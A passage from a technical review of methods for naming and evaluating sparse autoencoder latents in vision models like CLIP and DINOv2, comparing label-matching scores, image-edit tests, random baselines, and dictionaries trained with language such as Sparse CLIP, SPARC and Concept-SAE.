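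Names that are too narrow pass even more easily. Every picture generated from "arch bridge" would activate a latent for arches, although the latent also fires on arcades and church doorways. The test doesn't include images that activate the latent but don't fit the name, so it can't measure misses.

### Comparing latents with human annotations

Human labels make it possible to test names without relying on a generator or a language model to judge the images. In a small experiment, Rao and colleagues used SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs labeled with attributes. They replaced their usual vocabulary with these attributes, so that text matching named each latent after the nearest attribute. They then removed latents with low alignment scores, merged latents with the same name, and compared the activity of those that remained with the human labels.

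The Jaccard index, the overlap measure from the "bridge" example, was 18.3%. CLIP itself reached 22.0% when the researchers used the attributes' text embeddings to retrieve images directly. The reported score for an earlier method in a similar setting was 15.7%.

If misses and false alarms are equally common, an overlap of 18.3% means that about 31% of the activations have the matching label and about 31% of the labels have a matching activation. For CLIP's own retrieval, both figures are about 36%. Even when given the right word, CLIP agreed poorly with the annotators, and the named latents did only slightly worse, so much of the disagreement probably comes from CLIP or the labels rather than from the naming.

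The comparison favors the latents in one respect, because the researchers had already removed those whose directions were far from every attribute. It also doesn't test the names that a user of the original dictionary sees, which come from a list of 20,000 English words. A latent named "lisbon" there would have received a different name here.

### Starting from the concept instead of the latent

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure, starting with a concept that people have labeled and looking for the latents that match it. They used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as "striped breast", and everyday scenes from COCO with labels for 80 kinds of object. On each dataset, they trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings.

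Each latent counts as either active or inactive on an image, and F1 measures how well its activity matches the label. Because an SAE may split a concept among several latents, the researchers also search for small groups:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the labeled images, giving more weight to avoiding false alarms than to avoiding misses.
2. Set aside the labeled images on which this latent is active, and choose the latent that best matches the rest.
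3. Treat the concept as detected whenever any of the chosen latents is active.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

For example, suppose 60 images show bridges, 40 with arches and 20 without. One latent fires on exactly the 40 images with arches and has an F1 of 0.80. Another fires on the 20 without arches and on 5 images that don't show bridges, for an F1 of 0.47. Together they cover all 60 bridge images with 5 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.96. The second latent would look like a poor match for "bridge" if judged separately, but the dictionary as a whole represents bridges well.

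Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes had groups of five or fewer. One latent can also belong to several groups. The researchers suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share a latent for yellow, with other latents representing the body part. In that case, none of the three labels would be a good name for the shared latent.

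In every case, a linear classifier trained on the labels did much better than the latents. The embeddings therefore contain information about these concepts that the SAEs don't isolate in single latents or small groups of them.

Some of the closest matches were wrong. The latent matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of which showed no ball, so "tennis" might have been a better name. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts. In other cases the annotators made the mistake, such as leaving "striped breast" off a bird that clearly had stripes. The matching score counts all of these as errors by the latents.

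### Changing one thing in the image

A latent for tennis can match "sports ball" well because the two usually appear together. To separate such concepts, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. This produced 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They checked every scene pair by hand, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A later blind check suggested that about 10% of the unflagged bird edits were faulty.

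If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the group for the added attribute switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. In an invented set of 100 pairs, the "spotted" group switches on in 40 and off in 5, and the "solid" group switches on in 10 and off in 30. The score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55, out of a maximum of 2. For the scenes, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1.

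A good match with the labels didn't guarantee a good response to edits. The two scores were positively correlated across the bird SAEs trained on CLIP, but across the scene SAEs they were almost unrelated for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents. A name chosen because it agrees with labels on ordinary photographs may therefore describe something that merely appears alongside the concept.

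Klotz and colleagues also measured how often groups switched on or off when the edit concerned some other attribute. This happened in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. They describe these values as low, and most groups did stay stable. Still, a reader who trusted the names would wrongly infer a change in about one in five cases for birds. Faulty edits explain some of these cases, and attributes of neighboring body parts may explain others.

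Larger dictionaries often made the response to edits worse. For top-k SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For scenes, the response to edits began to fall beyond about 1,000 latents in ordinary and batch top-k SAEs. The hierarchical SAE kept improving up to 2,048, though its scores were lower overall. The decline was milder with DINOv2, so the best size depends on the vision model and the images.

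The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. That advice fits these two fairly small image collections, where the larger SAEs may have begun to overfit, but it doesn't mean that 8,192 latents are too many for a dictionary trained on three million varied pictures.

### What a random dictionary scores

A dictionary's score means little without a baseline from an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE's match with human labels improved steadily as they added latents. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a label by chance. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes. For a hierarchical SAE trained on scenes, the F1 of groups of up to ten latents was 0.34 above this baseline with 256 latents and 0.40 above it with 2,048.

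They then checked whether several measures could distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. The match with labels dropped clearly for both, and the response to edits fell almost to zero. The average monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves the neighbors of each embedding was even higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A dictionary can therefore do well on measures like the last two even if its latents have no recognizable meaning.

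In Ferrando and colleagues' two tests, random directions scored far below real latents on generated pictures but only slightly below them on image regions. Much of the score on image regions therefore did not depend on the latent.

A random dictionary is a fairly easy baseline, though. Beating it shows that the latents or names carry some information, but a dictionary full of associated names such as "lisbon" would beat it too. Comparing against the scores for the names of other latents in the same dictionary would be a harder test, especially if those latents had similar images.

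### Which scores fall when a name is too broad or too narrow?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They altered a concept's labels, either removing some from images that had the concept or adding some to images that lacked it. A useful score should fall in both cases, but many commonly used scores barely changed.

The "bridge" example shows why. The latent fires on 100 arched structures in a collection of 1,000 images. Suppose that the judges make no mistakes, that the generated pictures resemble the matching images in the collection, and that the latent is equally strong whenever it is active. The four names then get these scores:

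| Name | Overlap | Correlation | Accuracy on a balanced set | AUC on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 33% | 0.48 | 69% | 0.78 |
| arch bridge | 40% | 0.61 | 70% | 0.95 |
| built structure | 25% | 0.41 | 83% | 0.58 |
| arched structure | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.95 |

On generated pictures, "arch bridge" ties with the correct name. On a balanced set, "built structure" scores higher than "arch bridge", although three quarters of the built structures don't activate the latent. Overlap and correlation clearly separate the right name from all the others.

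Balanced sets make broad names look better than they are, especially when a latent is rarely active. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of 10,000 images, and its name fits 90% of the active images and 10% of the inactive ones. The name's accuracy on a balanced set is 90%. But in the full collection, the name fits 90 active images and 990 inactive ones, so only 8% of the images that fit the name activate the latent.

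Correlation loses its advantage if the sample contains only very strong images and a few random ones, as in the simulation test. In the "bridge" example, the five strong images would all show arch bridges. The five random images have a 73% chance of including no arcade, vault or doorway, and "arch bridge" would then predict the activations perfectly. Testing the name on a random sample of the whole collection avoids this problem, but takes tens of thousands of images for a latent that fires on one image in a thousand.

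### What each test found

The tests use different latents, images and definitions of an error, so their results can't be averaged into a single rate of wrong names. In several tests, the errors also include mistakes by a captioner, a judge or an annotator.

| Test | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Chiaburu and colleagues) | Predicted activations that don't rise and fall with the true ones | Average correlation of 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect |
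| Yes-or-no questions (Meissen and colleagues) | An active image judged not to fit the name, or an inactive one judged to fit | About 30% of judgments on balanced sets, where guessing gives 50% |
| Known face attributes (Meissen and colleagues) | The same, for classifiers with known meanings | F1 of 85.2% to 87.5%, against 88.2% for the true names |
| Generated pictures (Ferrando and colleagues) | A picture made from the name activates the latent less than a random photograph | 9% to 34% of comparisons, where chance gives 50% |
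| SUN Attributes (Rao and colleagues) | An activation without the matching label, or a label without the activation | Overlap of 18.3%, against 22.0% for CLIP retrieval |
| Matching to labeled objects (Klotz and colleagues) | The same, for the best group of latents | F1 of 0.34 to 0.40 above an untrained SAE, for one SAE type on scenes |
| Edited images (Klotz and colleagues) | A group of latents switches on or off although its attribute wasn't edited | 21% of cases for birds, 12% for scenes |

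## Can a dictionary be trained so that its latents are easier to name?

An ordinary SAE is trained without words, so nothing in its training favors latents that a word could describe. Some researchers have therefore added language to the training. Byrman and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned an SAE toward words. With any of these methods, a higher score for the names doesn't by itself show that they have become more accurate.

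### Training CLIP itself to be sparse

*Sparse CLIP* changes CLIP itself instead of using an SAE. It trains a ViT-L/14 from scratch on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, with the shared space widened from 768 entries to 55,296 and a ReLU added at the end of each encoder so that no entry can be negative. Each entry, which the paper calls a feature, serves as a latent.

CLIP's loss then rewards an image and its caption for activating the same features, because a feature adds to their dot product only if it is active in both. In an invented example, an image has activations (3, 4, 0) and its caption has (3, 0, 4). Both vectors have length 5 and they share only the first feature, so their cosine is 9/25, or 0.36. If the caption's activations were also (3, 4, 0), the cosine would be 1.

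In smaller trial runs, both the ReLU and the extra width mattered. Without the ReLU, every feature stayed active however wide the space was. With the ReLU but no extra width, accuracy fell. Keeping the temperature from dropping too low also made the features sparser, and the researchers trained two final models with different minimum temperatures.

| Measure | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
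| Share of features active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average over ImageNet and five related test sets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Captions for which the right image ranks first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Images for which the right caption ranks first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity barely reduces performance in classification, but reduces it by up to 5.7 points in matching images with captions. The researchers suspect that the sparse features concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test usually mention several things. If so, a feature named "dog" might not activate for a dog in the background.

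### How well do words describe the sparse features?

The researchers name each feature using the words that activate it most. Their vocabulary of 98,619 words consists of one word from each synonym group in the WordNet database and 20,000 common English words. Because there is no decoder, a name can't match a decoder direction but misdescribe when the feature fires. However, words and images pass through different encoders, which may represent the same concept differently.

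By the researchers' measure, most features respond to both images and text. They say that most latents in earlier SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP's shared space responded to only one. A word is a more plausible name for a feature that it activates than for one that no text activates.

They checked the names by comparing each feature's top words with its top images from a sample of 80,000. They report that the two agreed closely for most features, but they give no error rate. The examples they print include clear matches, such as "dog" and "cat", and some that fit less well:

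- A feature they call "British" is most active on images of British money, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. Taking the top word as the name could repeat the "lisbon" mistake.
- A feature whose text activations settled on "conjunctivitis" still responds to some pictures of eye makeup. The researchers think the model may have trouble telling makeup from inflamed eyes.
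- A feature for the dog rose, a wild flower, also responds to rose hips, the plant's fruit.

The "conjunctivitis" feature shows that a feature can respond to both words and images without the word being right for all the images.

The researchers also measured how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. The sparser model scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 for an SAE trained on a smaller CLIP model and 0.485 for the image collection as a whole. This favors the sparser model, although model size could explain part of the difference. The measure doesn't use the names, so it can't detect mislabeled features.

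A steering experiment tests the link with words more directly. The researchers connected the sparser model to a language model and asked it for the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When they switched off the features that the correct class name activated most, the answers moved away from that name. When they turned up the features for a different class, the answers moved toward it. This suggests that a word can be used to find features with roughly the right effects. It doesn't show that a reader who starts from a feature can trust its name, because the feature that "dog" activates most could also respond to wolves.

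Sparse CLIP is a new model, and its features don't show what an existing CLIP model represents, as the paper acknowledges. The method is therefore useful to someone choosing a model to build on, but it can't help explain one already in use.

### Removing latents that score badly

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original vision model and edit its SAE. They delete latents that seem unhelpful and add units trained to match concepts from a user's list. Their main example is a hierarchical SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on a late layer of CLIP ViT-L/14.

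They give every latent two scores. The interpretability score is the one CLIP-Dissect gives the word it picks as the latent's name, and it measures how well that word matches the latent's activations. For steerability, they show the multimodal model LLaVA a white image, set the latent to a high value, and ask for a one-word description. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the latent's name. For example, LLaVA answered "dishwasher" for a latent named "dishwasher" and "fax" for one named "file cabinet".

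They then divided the latents into four groups, using the average of each score as the cutoff. In the appendix, they also tried the average steerability score of CLIP's own neurons as a lower cutoff.

| Group | Average as cutoff | CLIP's neurons as steerability cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 36.3% | 17.9% |
| High interpretability only | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| High steerability only | 25.0% | 43.4% |
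| High on both | 18.8% | 29.1% |

With the original cutoffs, 81% of the latents fail at least one test, and 71% still do with the lower cutoff. But an average is a poor cutoff, because some latents fall below it however good they all are, so these percentages don't measure the share of wrong names.

In the table, 38.7% of latents score above average on interpretability and 43.9% on steerability. If the two scores were unrelated, 17.0% of latents would be above average on both, and the actual figure is 18.8%. A name that matches a latent's activating images well is therefore only slightly more likely than other names to describe the latent's effect on LLaVA.

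The effect also depends on the model that receives the embedding. Kulkarni and colleagues trained similar concept units for LLaVA and for an image generator. Across 1,329 shared concepts, the steerability scores in the two models correlated at 0.06, though the generator used a different version of CLIP and its scores were calculated differently.

They also measured what share of the concepts in several lists became the name of at least one latent. It was 96% for a list of 1,197 visual concepts, 55% and 73% for two lists related to ImageNet, and 28% for 20,000 common English words. They conclude that SAEs often lack the concepts a user wants. That may be true, but the count can be wrong in both directions. Each latent gets only one name, so "bridge" counts as missing if "bridges" always scores slightly higher, and a concept counts as present even if its only latent is misnamed.

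### Where the gain comes from

Kulkarni and colleagues freeze the 30,000 latents with the highest sum of the two scores and delete the rest. They then add a unit for each concept on the user's list that isn't already the name of a retained latent. CLIP rates every training image for every concept, and each new unit learns to reproduce the ratings for its own concept. The new units also learn to restore what the deleted latents contributed to the reconstruction, and to encode each concept clearly enough that it can be recovered from the reconstruction.

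The reported gains, averaged over two versions of LLaVA and the image generator, are 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The table breaks down the results for one version of LLaVA. Steerability here is measured with the version of the test that sets every other latent to zero.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect score | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
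| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Retained latents and new units together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Deleting latents accounts for 0.084 of the 0.090 rise in the CLIP-Dissect score. The new units add only 0.006 and slightly lower the average steerability. The retained latents are unchanged, so deletion raises the average score only by removing low-scoring latents. This is useful to someone who wants a dictionary with fewer doubtful names, but it doesn't correct any of those names.

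The researchers also use the same kind of score to choose the latents and to grade the result, which makes some improvement almost certain. To guard against this, they repeated the grading with seven CLIP-like models. The edited dictionary scored higher with every one, so the gain doesn't depend on a single model. But models trained on similar web captions may share false associations. If they all rate photographs of lakes highly for "canoeing", a unit trained on those ratings will fire on lakes with no canoes and still score well. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on CLIP-Dissect to assign accurate concepts.

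A measure that does not use the names provides some support. The average similarity between a latent's activating images rose from 0.517 to 0.556, which suggests that the remaining latents are somewhat more coherent. Checking whether their names are also more accurate would require testing them against images that people have labeled.

### One set of latents for several models

Text matching can't name the latents of a vision model that has no text encoder. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) offers a way around this by training one set of 8,192 latents on three models at once: DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. Each model has its own encoder and decoder weights, but each latent is meant to represent the same concept in all three. Latent 279, for example, responds to cats in both image models and to the word "cat" in captions. SPARC doesn't assign names, but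 the captions that activate a latent like this one suggest its name.

Training connects the three models in two ways. For each captioned image, the program adds up the models' pre-activation values for each latent, then lets all three models use only the 64 latents with the highest totals. The loss also trains each model's activations to reconstruct the embeddings of all three models.

To measure agreement, the researchers took the 50 examples that most activate a latent in each model, counted the human labels on those images, and compared the counts between models. The score ranges from 0 for no labels in common to 1 for identical counts. For each of 432 labels, they also tested how well the best single latent predicts that label. A lower loss is better, and guessing gives 0.693. The table shows the results of removing either link or both.

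| Training | Agreement | Loss, CLIP images | Loss, CLIP text | Loss, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both links | 0.80 | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Shared selection only | 0.73 | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Neither | 0.17 | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |

The links greatly increased agreement across models, but the version with both links was the worst at predicting labels in all three models, by a small margin for CLIP images and a larger one for text. Its individual latents therefore don't fit human labels quite as well. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues caution that this test may not reflect how interpretable the latents are.

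The shared selection also produces some of the agreement automatically. If a latent is selected for only 50 images, those will be its top images in every model where it is active, and the agreement will be perfect even if the images have nothing in common. In SPARC, however, an average of 80% of a latent's ten strongest images for CLIP's image encoder carry the same label, compared with 60% for an earlier method of training one dictionary on several models. SPARC's figure drops to 53% when all the images are counted instead of the top ten, so a name based on the strongest images would often be too narrow.

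A hospital could try this with its skin-lesion classifier, using doctors' notes as the text. The names would depend on how reliably the notes describe what is visible in the photographs.

### Choosing the concepts first

In the methods so far, training determines what most of the latents mean. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a list of concepts, such as "beard" and "eyes". A multimodal model judges whether each concept is present in a training image, and a segmentation model marks where it is. One part of the dictionary learns to predict each concept's presence and location from the vision model's activations. Another 36 units, called free tokens, then learn to reconstruct whatever the listed concepts leave out.

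Names chosen this way should predict images fairly well, because training fits the units to labels for those names. Ding and colleagues also tested whether the concept units capture the right part of the image. In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, reconstruction from facial concepts alone had 1.40 to 1.47 times as much error in the background as in the face. The ratio was about 1 for an earlier method that learns only from whether each concept is present, so marking the location seems to help.

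The test treats the whole face as one region, however. A unit named "eyes" that actually responded to mouths would do just as well.

An editing experiment is similarly coarse. When the network mistook a man for a woman, the researchers raised the values of the units named "beard" and "Adam's apple", which often corrected the prediction. Raising any unit that tends to be active on men's faces might have had the same effect, whatever its name.

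Fixing the names first is also possible for an existing classifier, without retraining it. A language model lists concepts for each class, and CLIP rates how strongly each region of an image matches each concept. Write $A$ for the classifier's activations, with one row per region, and $U$ for CLIP's ratings. The program keeps $U$ fixed and looks for the directions $V$ that minimize

$$\|A - U V^\top\|^2$$

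An ordinary dictionary learns both $U$ and $V$, so its activations can represent anything that helps the reconstruction. Here, each direction has to help reconstruct the regions that CLIP assigned to its word.

In an invented example with one concept, "bridge", CLIP scores three regions 1, 0.5 and 0. The classifier's activations for them are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The best direction for "bridge" is (2, 0). Multiplying it by each region's score reproduces the first two activations exactly but leaves all of the third, (0, 3), unexplained. So the classifier represents something other than "bridge" in the third region, but the method cannot name it.

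Researchers who tried this on photographs and medical images also ran a control in which CLIP's ratings were not fixed. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the explanations became much worse at identifying what the classifier's decisions depended on. The link with language can therefore improve the explanations as well as supply labels, but it doesn't guarantee that each word is right, because CLIP may rate the regions wrongly.

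Others learn the whole conversion from embeddings to named concepts. Peirone (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, trains on many images together, whereas SpLiCE solves for each image's words separately. The training loss preserves how the images relate to one another, and Peirone reports that the resulting concepts agree with human perception. The loss alone can't ensure this agreement, because swapping the names of two concepts would leave the relations between images unchanged.

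### What a fixed list leaves out

A preset list of concepts makes a dictionary easy to read but limits what a reader can discover. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, warns that a preset vocabulary can bias an explanation and miss important parts of the model's computation. Sammani (2026), in *CLIP Free Label Free Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, argues that when CLIP supplies the concept labels for another model, people interpret that model through CLIP's notion of similarity instead of the model's own.

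Dreyer and colleagues found a latent for reddish color in a skin-lesion model. A dictionary built from a list of diagnostic terms without "reddish" would have had no unit named for this color, and the color's influence might have appeared under another term or not at all. An ordinary SAE could find the latent, but someone would then have to name it.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared a dictionary that kept some of the SAE's discovered latents with one that used only units for the listed concepts. Without the SAE, the CLIP-Dissect score, which measures how well the names match, rose from 0.244 to 0.308, the highest of any complete dictionary in that comparison. Steerability, which measures control over the model's output, fell from 0.261 to 0.238.

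They also switched off the original latents one at a time and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose.

| Group of latents | Average rise in error, in millionths |
|---|---|
| Low on both scores | 16 |
| High steerability only | 11 |
| High on both scores | 3.9 |
| High interpretability only | 1.4 |

The latents pruned first, which are low on both scores, contribute about four times as much to the reconstruction as those high on both. A low score may mean that the latent is polysemantic, that the list has no word for it, or that CLIP can't recognize what it responds to. In each case, deleting the latent removes something the vision model represents.

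CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 73.8% with the edited SAE and 74.1% with the original. So the edited SAE keeps nearly all the information needed to tell ImageNet's classes apart, but this test can't detect the loss of other information.

Ding and colleagues avoid part of the problem by keeping some units free. But they found meaningful free tokens through a manual search, so any concepts the list leaves out still have to be named after training.
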